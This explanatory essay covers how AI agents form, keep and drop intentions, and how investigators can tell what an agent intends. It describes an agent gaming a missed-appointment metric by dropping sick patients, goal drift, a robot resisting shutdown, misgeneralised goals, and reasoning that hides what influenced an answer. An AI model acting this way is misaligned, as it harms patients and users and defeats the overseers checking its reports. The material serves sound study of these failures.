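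Format is much less of a problem for an agent that uses tool calls than for a robot, because programmers have defined what a valid request looks like and the agent already produces text. But a valid request can still fail to match the intention. If the agent writes 03/04 to mean 3 April and the supplier's software reads it as 4 March, Mrs Khan gets no useful reminder, even though every program has worked correctly. A person reaching for the wrong letter would probably see her mistake, whereas the agent learns only what the software reports. A reply of "accepted" may mean only that the request was in the right form, so the agent should read back the scheduled date and compare it with the appointment.

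Unlike the motor system, software also doesn't adjust an action to its purpose. A person's grip on a cup depends on whether she means to drink from it, but the program that sends a text works the same way whatever the agent hopes to achieve. If the supplier's confirmation gets lost, a program that repeats unanswered requests may send Mrs Khan the same reminder five times. Programmers can prevent this by giving each request a unique number, so that the supplier's system can detect and ignore repeats.

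## When to keep, revise or drop an intention

Both a program that keeps resending an unanswered request and the agent that started it need a rule for when to give up. Suppose the clinic's agent has chosen a supplier and is connecting the supplier's system to the appointment records. The agent might never finish if it compared suppliers again after every step, but if it never reconsidered, it would carry on even after the supplier went bankrupt or the clinic stopped taking bookings.

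### What a review is worth

Suppose reviewing the reminder scheme would take 2 staff hours, and switching to a better plan would save 30. If there is a 5 per cent chance of finding a better plan, the review saves 1.5 hours on average, which is less than the 2 hours it takes. At 20 per cent it saves 6 hours on average, for a net gain of 4. The review breaks even when the chance is 2/30, or just under 7 per cent.

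Switching plans can disrupt other plans, and the time needed to rearrange them reduces the saving. If the receptionists have arranged their mornings around the text reminders and would need 12 hours to rearrange them, a better plan saves only 18 hours, and the break-even chance rises to 11 per cent. The case for leaving a plan alone tends to get stronger as more plans depend on it.

The chance of finding something better also depends on how much has changed since the last review. If that chance grows by 2 percentage points a week, a review isn't worthwhile after three weeks but is after four. If it grows by 10 points a week, a weekly review is worthwhile. But an agent seldom knows these figures, and estimating them carefully could take longer than the review itself.

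### Habits of not reconsidering

People mostly avoid this calculation by relying on habit. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, asks when such habits are reasonable. A person has to reconsider if he learns that he can't do what he intended, but not if he learns of another point in the plan's favour. The hard cases lie in between. In one of Bratman's examples, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them. He might choose better if he thought again, but the improvement might not be worth the effort. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan that he would have dropped if he had reconsidered it.

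According to Bratman, a habit of reconsidering some plans and not others is reasonable if it serves a person's desires well enough in the long run. Keeping to a plan out of such a habit is reasonable too. Like deciding early, the habit helps people coordinate with others and finish long projects.

The main objection resembles J. J. C. Smart's complaint that keeping a promise that does no good is "rule-worship". By the same reasoning, a theatre-goer who can see that he would be better off leaving, but stays because his habit of sticking to plans usually serves him well, is worshipping a habit. Bratman replies that the habit applies only when it isn't obvious whether changing course would be better. If it obviously would be, even allowing for the time and effort of reconsidering, a person has to reconsider unless he has some reason to distrust his judgement. Someone who resolved to stop after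 two drinks has such a reason when a third starts to look sensible.

Edward McClennen thinks that people should sometimes be more resolute than this. In a puzzle devised by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make her ill but not kill her. The money arrives in the morning, before she has to drink. By the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and if she realizes this at midnight, she can't form the intention. McClennen recommends a policy of sticking to such plans, because people who have it get the money. Bratman rejects this because drinking would be pointless by the afternoon. A defender of McClennen can answer that she foresaw all of this at midnight, so she has already considered the question properly and doesn't need to reopen it.

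Hinchman (2017) asks why a person's view at the time of acting shouldn't decide what is rational for her to do then. He answers that someone who forms an intention expects to be swept along by a story about herself in which she carries it out. This answer fits an intention to write a book better than an intention to send a text message.

Bratman suggests that designers of machines can ignore Smart's objection. A designer can install whichever policy works best overall, even one that makes no exception when breaking it would obviously be better, because she doesn't have to follow it herself. This is plausible for a delivery robot that can't reason about why it has its policy. A language-model agent can reason about its instructions, so it may face the same conflict as Bratman's theatre-goer, between following the policy and doing what seems best in the particular case.

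### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

A designer also has to decide what should end a commitment. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three strategies. The table gives each in a simplified form of the persistent-goal notation, where BEL means belief and ∨ means "or".

| Commitment | The agent intends *p* until | If no supplier can send texts | If the agent no longer has the goal of sending them |
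|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(*p*) | Carries on | Carries on |
| Single-minded | BEL(*p*) ∨ not BEL(*p* is possible) | Stops | Carries on |
| Open-minded | BEL(*p*) ∨ not GOAL(*p* is possible) | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded agent stops in the first case because Rao and Georgeff let an agent have only goals it believes it can achieve. Single-minded commitment is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal.

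An agent can also be open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, which means it may change its goal but keeps to a method once it has chosen one. Rao and Georgeff find this combination particularly interesting, but the reverse seems safer for an agent that works for somebody else. The clinic's agent should keep the director's goal until she changes it, and readily give up a supplier that doesn't work out.

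Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent, which can drop an intention only by coming to believe that it has succeeded, will eventually believe that it has achieved what it intended. The proof assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever, so the agent must eventually form this belief, whether or not it is true. As Rao and Georgeff point out, the result holds even if the agent never acts on its intention. Their stronger theorems add conditions on what the agent does and believes, but a designer should still be wary of requiring an agent to finish when it can finish only by concluding that it has succeeded.

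These strategies determine what would end a commitment, but not how often the agent should check for it. A single-minded agent that never checks whether its supplier is still in business will behave like a blindly committed one.

### The Tileworld experiments

To compare policies, researchers needed a world whose rate of change they could control. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes such a world, a grid where an agent moves around obstacles and pushes tiles into holes, each worth a number of points. Holes appear while the agent works, so it may have to decide whether to abandon one hole for another. The grid represents an office where a robot delivers messages.

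Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how the agent deliberated. In the simpler version it chose the hole with the most points. In the other it also considered distance, using the formula

likely value = points / (distance to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs).

Suppose a 12-point hole is 4 squares from the agent and needs two tiles, which are 3 and 5 squares from the hole. Its likely value is 12/(4 + 16), or 0.6. A 5-point hole that is 2 squares from the agent and needs one tile, 1 square from the hole, has a likely value of 5/(2 + 2), or 1.25, so the agent should fill the 5-point hole first.

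Once the agent had chosen a hole, it considered another only if that hole was worth more points by some margin. With a margin of 5, an agent filling the 5-point hole would stop when the 12-point hole appeared, calculate the likely values, and go back to filling the first. A higher margin would prevent this waste, but the agent would also miss some holes worth switching to. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend on the environment.

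*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simpler Tileworld and varied how often the agent reconsidered its intentions. Cautious agents deliberated at every tick, bold agents only after completing their current intention, and others after a fixed number of ticks. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did best because they wasted no time deliberating. When it changed very fast, cautious agents did best. This matches the clinic's calculation, in which faster change makes frequent reviews worthwhile.

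An agent that reviews its intentions on a timetable does so regardless of what has changed. Yet an agent heading for a 10-point hole can safely ignore a new 2-point hole but should probably look at a 50-point one. Cariani therefore prefers to let the options themselves trigger reconsideration. Comparing the overall value of each option would take nearly as much work as deliberating, so he proposes comparing single features that the agent can assess with almost no effort. The agent reopens a question if a new option beats the current choice by a wide enough margin on any one of these features.

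Suppose a Tileworld agent has 95 points, wants to reach 100 as soon as possible, and is on its way to a distant 20-point hole when a 5-point hole opens beside it. A rule that compares only points will ignore the new hole, but one that also compares distance will consider it. The clinic's agent could likewise compare suppliers' prices and how many patients each supplier can reach. Cariani's rule takes little computation to apply, but each extra feature gives a new option another way to trigger a review. With enough features, almost any supplier will be much better on at least one of them, and the agent will reconsider as often as a cautious one. Cariani says the proposal still needs to be compared with its rivals in simulations.

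### Keeping several intentions from interfering

An agent usually has several intentions at once, and it can undermine one while acting on another. Suppose the clinic's agent is sending reminders and also helping to move patients' records to the new computer system. It has time for both, but moving the records means locking the old database, which contains the phone numbers it needs for Wednesday's reminders. The agent can do both if it fetches the numbers before locking the database; otherwise, the reminders will fail.

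Cariani distinguishes two kinds of conflict by comparing each option's preconditions and consequences. Two options may have incompatible results, as when an agent considers signing an exclusive contract with each of two suppliers. Or one option may remove something the other needs before it can start, as when one locks a database that the other has to use. An agent can often avoid the second kind by changing the order of its steps.

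The intention progression problem is choosing which intention to advance next, and by which step. Checking every possible order quickly becomes impractical, since two four-step plans allow 70 orders and three allow 34,650. The agent could finish one plan before starting another, but a month-long move would then delay Wednesday's reminders. If it alternated between the plans, it might lock the database at the wrong moment.

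A better method is to list, for each plan, the conditions its later steps depend on. For the reminder plan, the list would include keeping the database readable until the agent has fetched the numbers. Before taking a step in any plan, the agent checks these lists. If the step would break a condition, the agent postpones it and works on something else. This takes much less work than comparing all the orders. Two plans can still end up waiting for each other, in which case the agent has to reconsider one of them.

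An agent that changes an intention also has to repair the plans around it. Cariani calls this repair revision and distinguishes it from reconsideration. In Cariani's example, a traveller plans a trip to New York to see a musical, then reconsiders when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. If he decides to go to the concert instead, he has to revise his other plans by cancelling his hotel and selling his ticket. Logicians including Thomas Icard, Emiliano Lorini and Andreas Herzig have modelled intention revision on belief revision, the study of how someone should adjust old beliefs to fit new information.

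Revision is easier if the agent records which intentions each step serves. For example, an agent that gives up on text reminders should cancel the supplier's contract, but keep exporting phone numbers every month if the nurses use them to arrange vaccinations. Without a record, it might keep paying the supplier or stop the export the nurses need.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Agents can also lose an intention without reconsidering it. Makowski (2016) argues in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* that Bratman's account of stability needs an additional norm for plans that people abandon in this way. In language-model agents, a gradual departure from the original goal is called goal drift.

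In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to switch. They measured drift by how much this pressure reduced the share of available money the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a drift score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

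When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to maximise profit. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only one, and to ignore the other completely, nearly eliminated the drift. The drift looks like too little commitment, because nobody had changed the goal or shown that it could not be achieved. But some of the emails came from the fund's own stakeholders, and an agent with only a brief instruction might reasonably take them as evidence of what the fund wanted.

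In a second experiment, agents failed in the opposite way, by staying too committed to a temporary goal after it had served its purpose. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Most agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64. Agents were also worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. The strongly worded instructions that worked against outside pressure didn't prevent this drift.

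To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, a word or fragment of a word. Most drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the original instruction didn't explain the drift. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that agents tend to copy their own past behaviour. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers treat it as only suggestive.

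### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models resist pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models had the strongly worded instructions, but only the older GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept drifting. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a harder test, GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Many of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks,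 although they were instructed to use the whole budget.

This matters wherever one agent takes over another's work. If a weaker agent at the clinic had spent a month turning away difficult patients, a stronger agent that read its records might turn them away too, even though the director had forbidden it.

Menon and colleagues also rewrote the original instruction partway through a run, without sending a message to announce the change, to test whether agents would notice the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models and Claude with reasoning switched. The models that failed were too committed to the old goal or hadn't noticed the change. General obedience didn't predict how well a model would resist drift. When a user's message contradicted the original instruction, Qwen3-235B followed the original instruction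 more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it drifted easily in the other tests.

A low drift score doesn't always mean good behaviour. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room in which the agent was told to treat insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifts in this simulation disobeys its instructions by treating sicker patients first. The researchers consider these results preliminary. All the models they tested date from 2024 or 2025, so the strongest current agents may recover better.

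### Errors over a long task

An agent can stay committed to a good plan and still fail to carry it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) studied how errors build up when language models carry out a plan they have been given. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of avoiding a mistake falls below half after 68 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9 per cent extends this to 692 steps, so a small improvement on each step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. But if agents copy their past behaviour, as the drift experiments suggest, one error may make the next more likely, and these figures will be too high.

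The agent is still trying to follow the plan when it makes these slips, so the problem isn't too little or too much commitment. Checking its work might help, but making it more determined would not help.

An agent can also lose part of an intention during a long task. When the record of its work grows too long, software often replaces the record with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* cites a 2026 paper by Shiyang Chen on how this can silently remove safety constraints. The clinic's agent might remain fully committed to reducing missed appointments but lose the instruction not to refuse patients.

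One response is to have a second model watch the agent as it works. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes training such a supervisor by reinforcement learning to detect and correct drift. A check at the end may come after the agent has wasted a lot of work, but drift is hard to catch earlier because each action may look plausible by itself. The supervisor also has to recognise good reasons to depart from the plan, or it would send the clinic's agent back to the bankrupt supplier.

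## How to tell what an artificial agent intends

A supervisor that watches for drift must know what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the clinic's director told her agent to lower the missed rate, and a month later she finds that it has taken the high-risk patients off the clinic's list. The rate has fallen from 18 to 11.25 per cent, and some of those patients are sicker because nobody is treating them. She wants to know whether the agent meant to remove them and whether it meant to harm them. She can't tell from the result, because an agent can cause things it didn't intend.

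### What would the agent have done otherwise?

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for whether an agent intended an outcome of its action. The agent intended the outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

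Call the chosen action *a*, the alternative *a′* and the outcome *o*, and let *U* measure how good a course of action is for the agent. The agent intended *o* if

*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a′*, with *o* fixed as it would be under *a*).

Suppose the clinic's agent cares only about the missed rate and could have done nothing instead of removing the high-risk patients. If another clinic were about to take over those patients, doing nothing would also bring the rate to 11.25 per cent. The agent would then have had no reason to remove them, so it intended the removal. Now suppose instead that the patients' health was certain to get worse even if they stayed on the list. Doing nothing would leave the rate at 18 per cent, so the agent would still prefer to remove them. It therefore didn't intend the harm to their health, though it may have foreseen it.

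| What is certain to happen anyway | Missed rate if the agent does nothing | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients leave the list | 11.25% | Yes |
| The missed rate falls to 11.25% | 11.25% | Yes |
| High-risk patients' health gets worse | 18% | No |

Comparing removal with reminders gives the same answers. If the high-risk patients were leaving anyway, reminders would cut the other patients' missed appointments from 90 to 60 in 800 bookings, or 7.5 per cent, which is better than the 11.25 per cent under removal. If only the high-risk patients' worse health were certain, reminders would bring the rate to 12 per cent, which is worse than removal.

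The same harm can be intended in one case and only foreseen in another. Suppose the agent had instead cancelled the patients' prescriptions so that they would end up in hospital, where they couldn't book appointments. If they were certain to end up in hospital anyway, the agent would have no reason to cancel the prescriptions, because doing nothing would lower the rate just as well. The agent would therefore have intended the harm as a means of lowering the rate.

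A harm that an agent didn't intend may still be its fault. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers what someone wanted to bring about, from indirect intent, which also covers almost certain side effects. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) measures blame separately from intention, based on how much another action would have reduced the chance of the harm and what the agent would have given up by taking it. At the clinic, reminders would have spared the patients but left the missed rate three-quarters of a percentage point higher, so removal scores badly on this measure even if the agent didn't intend the harm.

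### Several reasons, and luck

An agent may act to bring about several outcomes, and guaranteeing one of them may not change its decision. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 4 points to her and the donation costs her 5, so donating is worth 7. If she were certain to get any one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 4. She would still donate, so the simple test implies that she intended none of the benefits.

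Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. Guaranteeing any two of the benefits would make keeping the money worth 8, enough to match donating, so each benefit belongs to such a set and Alice intended all three. She didn't intend to sign up for the charity's newsletter, which also comes with donating, because removing it from any set wouldn't affect her choice.

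A similar restriction is needed to exclude outcomes that happen by chance. Suppose a program recommends videos and gets a reward whenever the user watches. It shows addictive videos, and the user watches them. On some evenings the user falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. The program intended the user to watch on the evenings when its choice of video determined whether the user watched. It didn't intend the watching recorded while the user slept, because the app would have kept running whatever video the program chose. Likewise, the agent at the clinic didn't intend the departure of a high-risk patient who was moving to another city that week anyway.

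This is the main difference from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, on which Ward and colleagues built theirs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first ask whether the agent intended to affect something, such as whether a patient survives an operation. If it did, they say it intended whichever possible result is best for the agent. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies, since the surgeon intended to affect the patient's survival and the best result was a cure. But if the recommender gets its highest reward when the user falls asleep, the definition implies that it intended the user to watch only while asleep, which it could not bring about.

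The two definitions also differ on unlikely outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, and suggest that she hopes to. By Ward and colleagues' test, a winner intended to win, since she wouldn't have bought the ticket if she were going to get the prize anyway. They allow unlikely outcomes to be intended because otherwise a person could escape a charge of intent by choosing a crime that would probably fail. The lottery case shows that their test identifies the goal of an action, not a commitment in Bratman's sense. They say that their notion is distinct from intentions for the future.

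### Choosing the comparison and the description

Whether an agent intended an outcome can also depend on which alternative the investigator compares its choice with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The pay is worth 5 points to him, and working subtracts 1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first, for a total of 7. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because either one alone would be worth less than 7 points to him. Compared with taking the second job, he intended only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money either way.

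What an agent counts as intending also depends on how the investigator divides the outcome into events. In a version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one person and stops before it reaches five others. If the model represents the collision and the death as separate events, the agent intended the collision but not the death, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If it represents them as a single event, the agent intended the death.

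The clinic's director could get either answer, depending on how she words the question. If she asks whether the agent intended "to leave vulnerable patients without a doctor", she has combined the removal with its effect on the patients, and the answer will be yes. Separating the two is fairer if the agent could have represented them separately. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) goes further, arguing that an agent can intend one thing without intending another that it believes to be equivalent. On that view, even an agent that knew removal always left patients without care might have intended only the removal.

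### Steps towards a goal

An agent usually intends both its goal and the steps that lead to it. A coffee-making robot in Ward and colleagues' examples has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. It intends all of these steps, because it could skip any that were certain to happen without its help. They are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they are useful for something else. Designers worry in particular about agents trying to stay switched on, because doing so is useful for so many purposes.

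Ward and colleagues proved that an investigator can rule out some intentions by drawing a diagram of causes. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes leads from its decision to the outcome, and from there to something it values. At the clinic, the agent's command causes the removal, which affects the missed rate. The removal also affects the patients' health, but if this has no further effect on the rate, the agent can't have intended to harm their health. A complete chain shows only that the agent could have intended an outcome. Whether it did depends on how much each effect matters to it.

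### Reading intentions from behaviour

The test requires knowing what the agent values and believes, which is usually what the investigator is trying to find out. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that relies on behaviour. The investigator fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. The director could run her agent on one copy of the booking system in which the high-risk patients have already left, and on another in which they remain but are sicker.

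The two versions give the same results if the agent always makes the best choice, even when its circumstances change, and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. The second condition matters when two choices are equally good. If the patients have already gone, for example, the rate is 11.25 per cent whether the agent issues the command to remove them or does nothing. The agent might issue the command anyway, and the director would wrongly conclude that it never intended the removal. She can avoid this by attaching a small penalty to each command.

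Watching an agent gives weaker evidence of its goal than intervening does, because several goals may fit the same behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that infers an agent's beliefs and desires from part of its path and uses them to predict its goal. Changing the inferred belief lowered the program's probability for the original goal, as it should, but only by about two percentage points when the program was given a quarter of the path.

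### Goals wrongly learned in training

The best-known case of an agent whose goal differed from its training reward comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run past obstacles and enemies and collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which had earned just as much reward during training.

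This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user states the wrong goal. The clinic's agent had a misspecified goal, because the director asked for a lower missed rate when she wanted more patients treated. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned a different goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment fits two goals equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments.

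Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to this agent. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent is almost certain to get the coin, yet it still carries on to the end of the level, so it wasn't going there to get the coin. They admit that this shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason, because they didn't check every combination of outcomes. Agents trained with coins in varied places passed the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels.

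The agent's success rate would have given the wrong impression of what it intended, because an agent running to the right will often hit a coin that happens to be in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at staying alive.

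"Reaching the end of the level" is also ambiguous, since the agent might have been heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there, so "moving right" describes its behaviour better. However, the part of its network that predicted future reward gave the highest value to standing beside the wall, with or without a coin. This part and the part that chose actions had learned different things, and neither had learned to treat the coin as the goal. The agent may therefore not have a single goal for an investigator to find.

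An agent can also keep pursuing an instrumental goal after it stops being useful. In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Fixing in advance how many chests would be opened, and seeing whether the agent still collected keys, would help to show whether it still wanted them for the chests.

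How an agent was trained can help an investigator guess what the agent has learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then trained most of them again with a new object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

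The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that nothing in training had required them to rank objects consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The values the agents learned in the first round also persisted after the second, and could prevent them from valuing new features. An agent's most recent instructions or training are therefore an incomplete guide to what it will pursue.

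It is harder to predict which features an agent will pick up. Brown and Young's agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The preference evidently depends on details of the set-up, so an investigator has to test for it.

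### GPT-4 and the word "banana"

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. In one case, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that GPT-4 gave the first answer in order to get him medical help.

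In another demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 stopped hinting and agreed that a banana would be good. If the question mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting at bananas. This control showed that GPT-4 didn't stop hinting just because the user mentioned a fruit.

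Another example shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach him to make explosives, since it refused once he claimed to know how.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have realised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it hadn't intended to teach him. Or it may have known all along, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful, in which case it may have taught him intentionally. An investigator could learn more by naming C-4 in the request without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If the model still refused, the name alone would have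 been enough to cause the change, and the refusal would not be evidence that it had wanted to teach him.

These demonstrations illustrate the method well, but they consist of only a few conversations with a model that is long out of date. Deciding whether two answers differ in meaning also took judgement.

### Limits of the test

As the C-4 case shows, a sentence meant to change one fact can also change what the model notices. Conversely, an agent may fail to notice that an outcome is already certain and carry on as before, so an investigator will miss an intention it had. This is a practical concern because the systems in Li and colleagues' experiments often failed to act on a changed rule that they had read correctly. The test works best on agents that respond well to changes.

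The behavioural test can also lead us to ascribe intentions too easily. A thermostat stops heating when something else warms the room, so by this test it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intentions to it.

Their definition also covers only a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, but the definition then treats everything the agent does as settled at the start. If the clinic's agent spent forty steps contacting suppliers before it removed anyone, the definition can't identify the step at which the agent began to aim at removal.

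*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) offers a measure of intention for agents that make a series of decisions. It compares the chance of an event under the agent's actual behaviour with the lowest and highest chances the agent could have brought about. Suppose a self-driving car could have made the chance of hitting a pedestrian anything from 1 to 21 per cent, and actually made it 16 per cent. The car's agency, the difference its choices could make, is 20 percentage points. Its intention quotient is (16 − 1)/(21 − 1), or 0.75. An investigator can track both numbers through the moments before a crash. If these provide too little evidence, the investigator adds similar situations that didn't occur and examines what the car would have done in them.

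But an agent can have a high quotient for an effect it foresaw but didn't intend. If removal is the most harmful thing the clinic's agent could do to the high-risk patients, its quotient for harming them is 1, even though it was only trying to lower the missed rate. The measure is therefore better for choosing which events to investigate than for explaining them. To explain one, the director would still have to hold an outcome fixed and see what changed.

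### The agent's own account and its written reasoning

Asking the agent why it removed the patients would be simpler. People's explanations of their actions are useful evidence of their intentions, though people can lie or be mistaken. A language model can also give a convincing explanation that doesn't describe what happened inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

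Models that only talk pose a further difficulty because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, conversation doesn't clearly separate what a model does from what it says. If a model asserts something and later contradicts it, none of its other behavior shows which of the two it believed. An agent that works with software has more opportunity to act against its words. If the clinic's agent says it removed the patients because they had moved away, the director can check whether it ever looked up their addresses.

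Written reasoning comes before the action, so it can't be a story made up afterwards. In one version of the banana demonstration, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 identified "monkey" as the first step in its written reasoning, and its messages followed that plan. An interpretation is more credible when the reasoning and the actions agree, particularly if we can use the reasoning to predict something that we couldn't predict from the instructions alone.

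But a model's reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. In another 2025 study from Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The researchers detected the hints' influence by comparing answers with and without them, a counterfactual test much like Ward and colleagues'.

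An agent's written reasoning also doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Oota and colleagues found that agents departed from the plans they had written. The reasoning is better evidence when changing the text changes the action, as happened when Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence in favour of a different move. It is also stronger evidence when it counts against the agent. If the clinic's agent wrote "removing these patients will bring the rate down", the director has strong evidence that it saw removal as a means, but she learns much less if it wrote nothing of the kind.

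### Plans inside networks

Researchers can also look for intentions inside an agent's neural network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning helps because a wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. Nobody gave the network a planning procedure or a model of the game's rules. The researchers counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

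To find plans, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square on the board, the probes predicted whether the player would step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made the network wait five turns before moving.

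A probe might detect information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built puzzles with a short and a long route and altered the network's activity to favour the long one. Altering activity in the final layer made the player take the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent after random changes of similar size. When the player had to push a box along the route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. So the plans guided the network's actions. The evidence that the network evaluated its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples the researchers inspected by eye.

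Language models can plan ahead in a limited way too. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the line, the words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active as possible endings, and it went on to end the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they introduced "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

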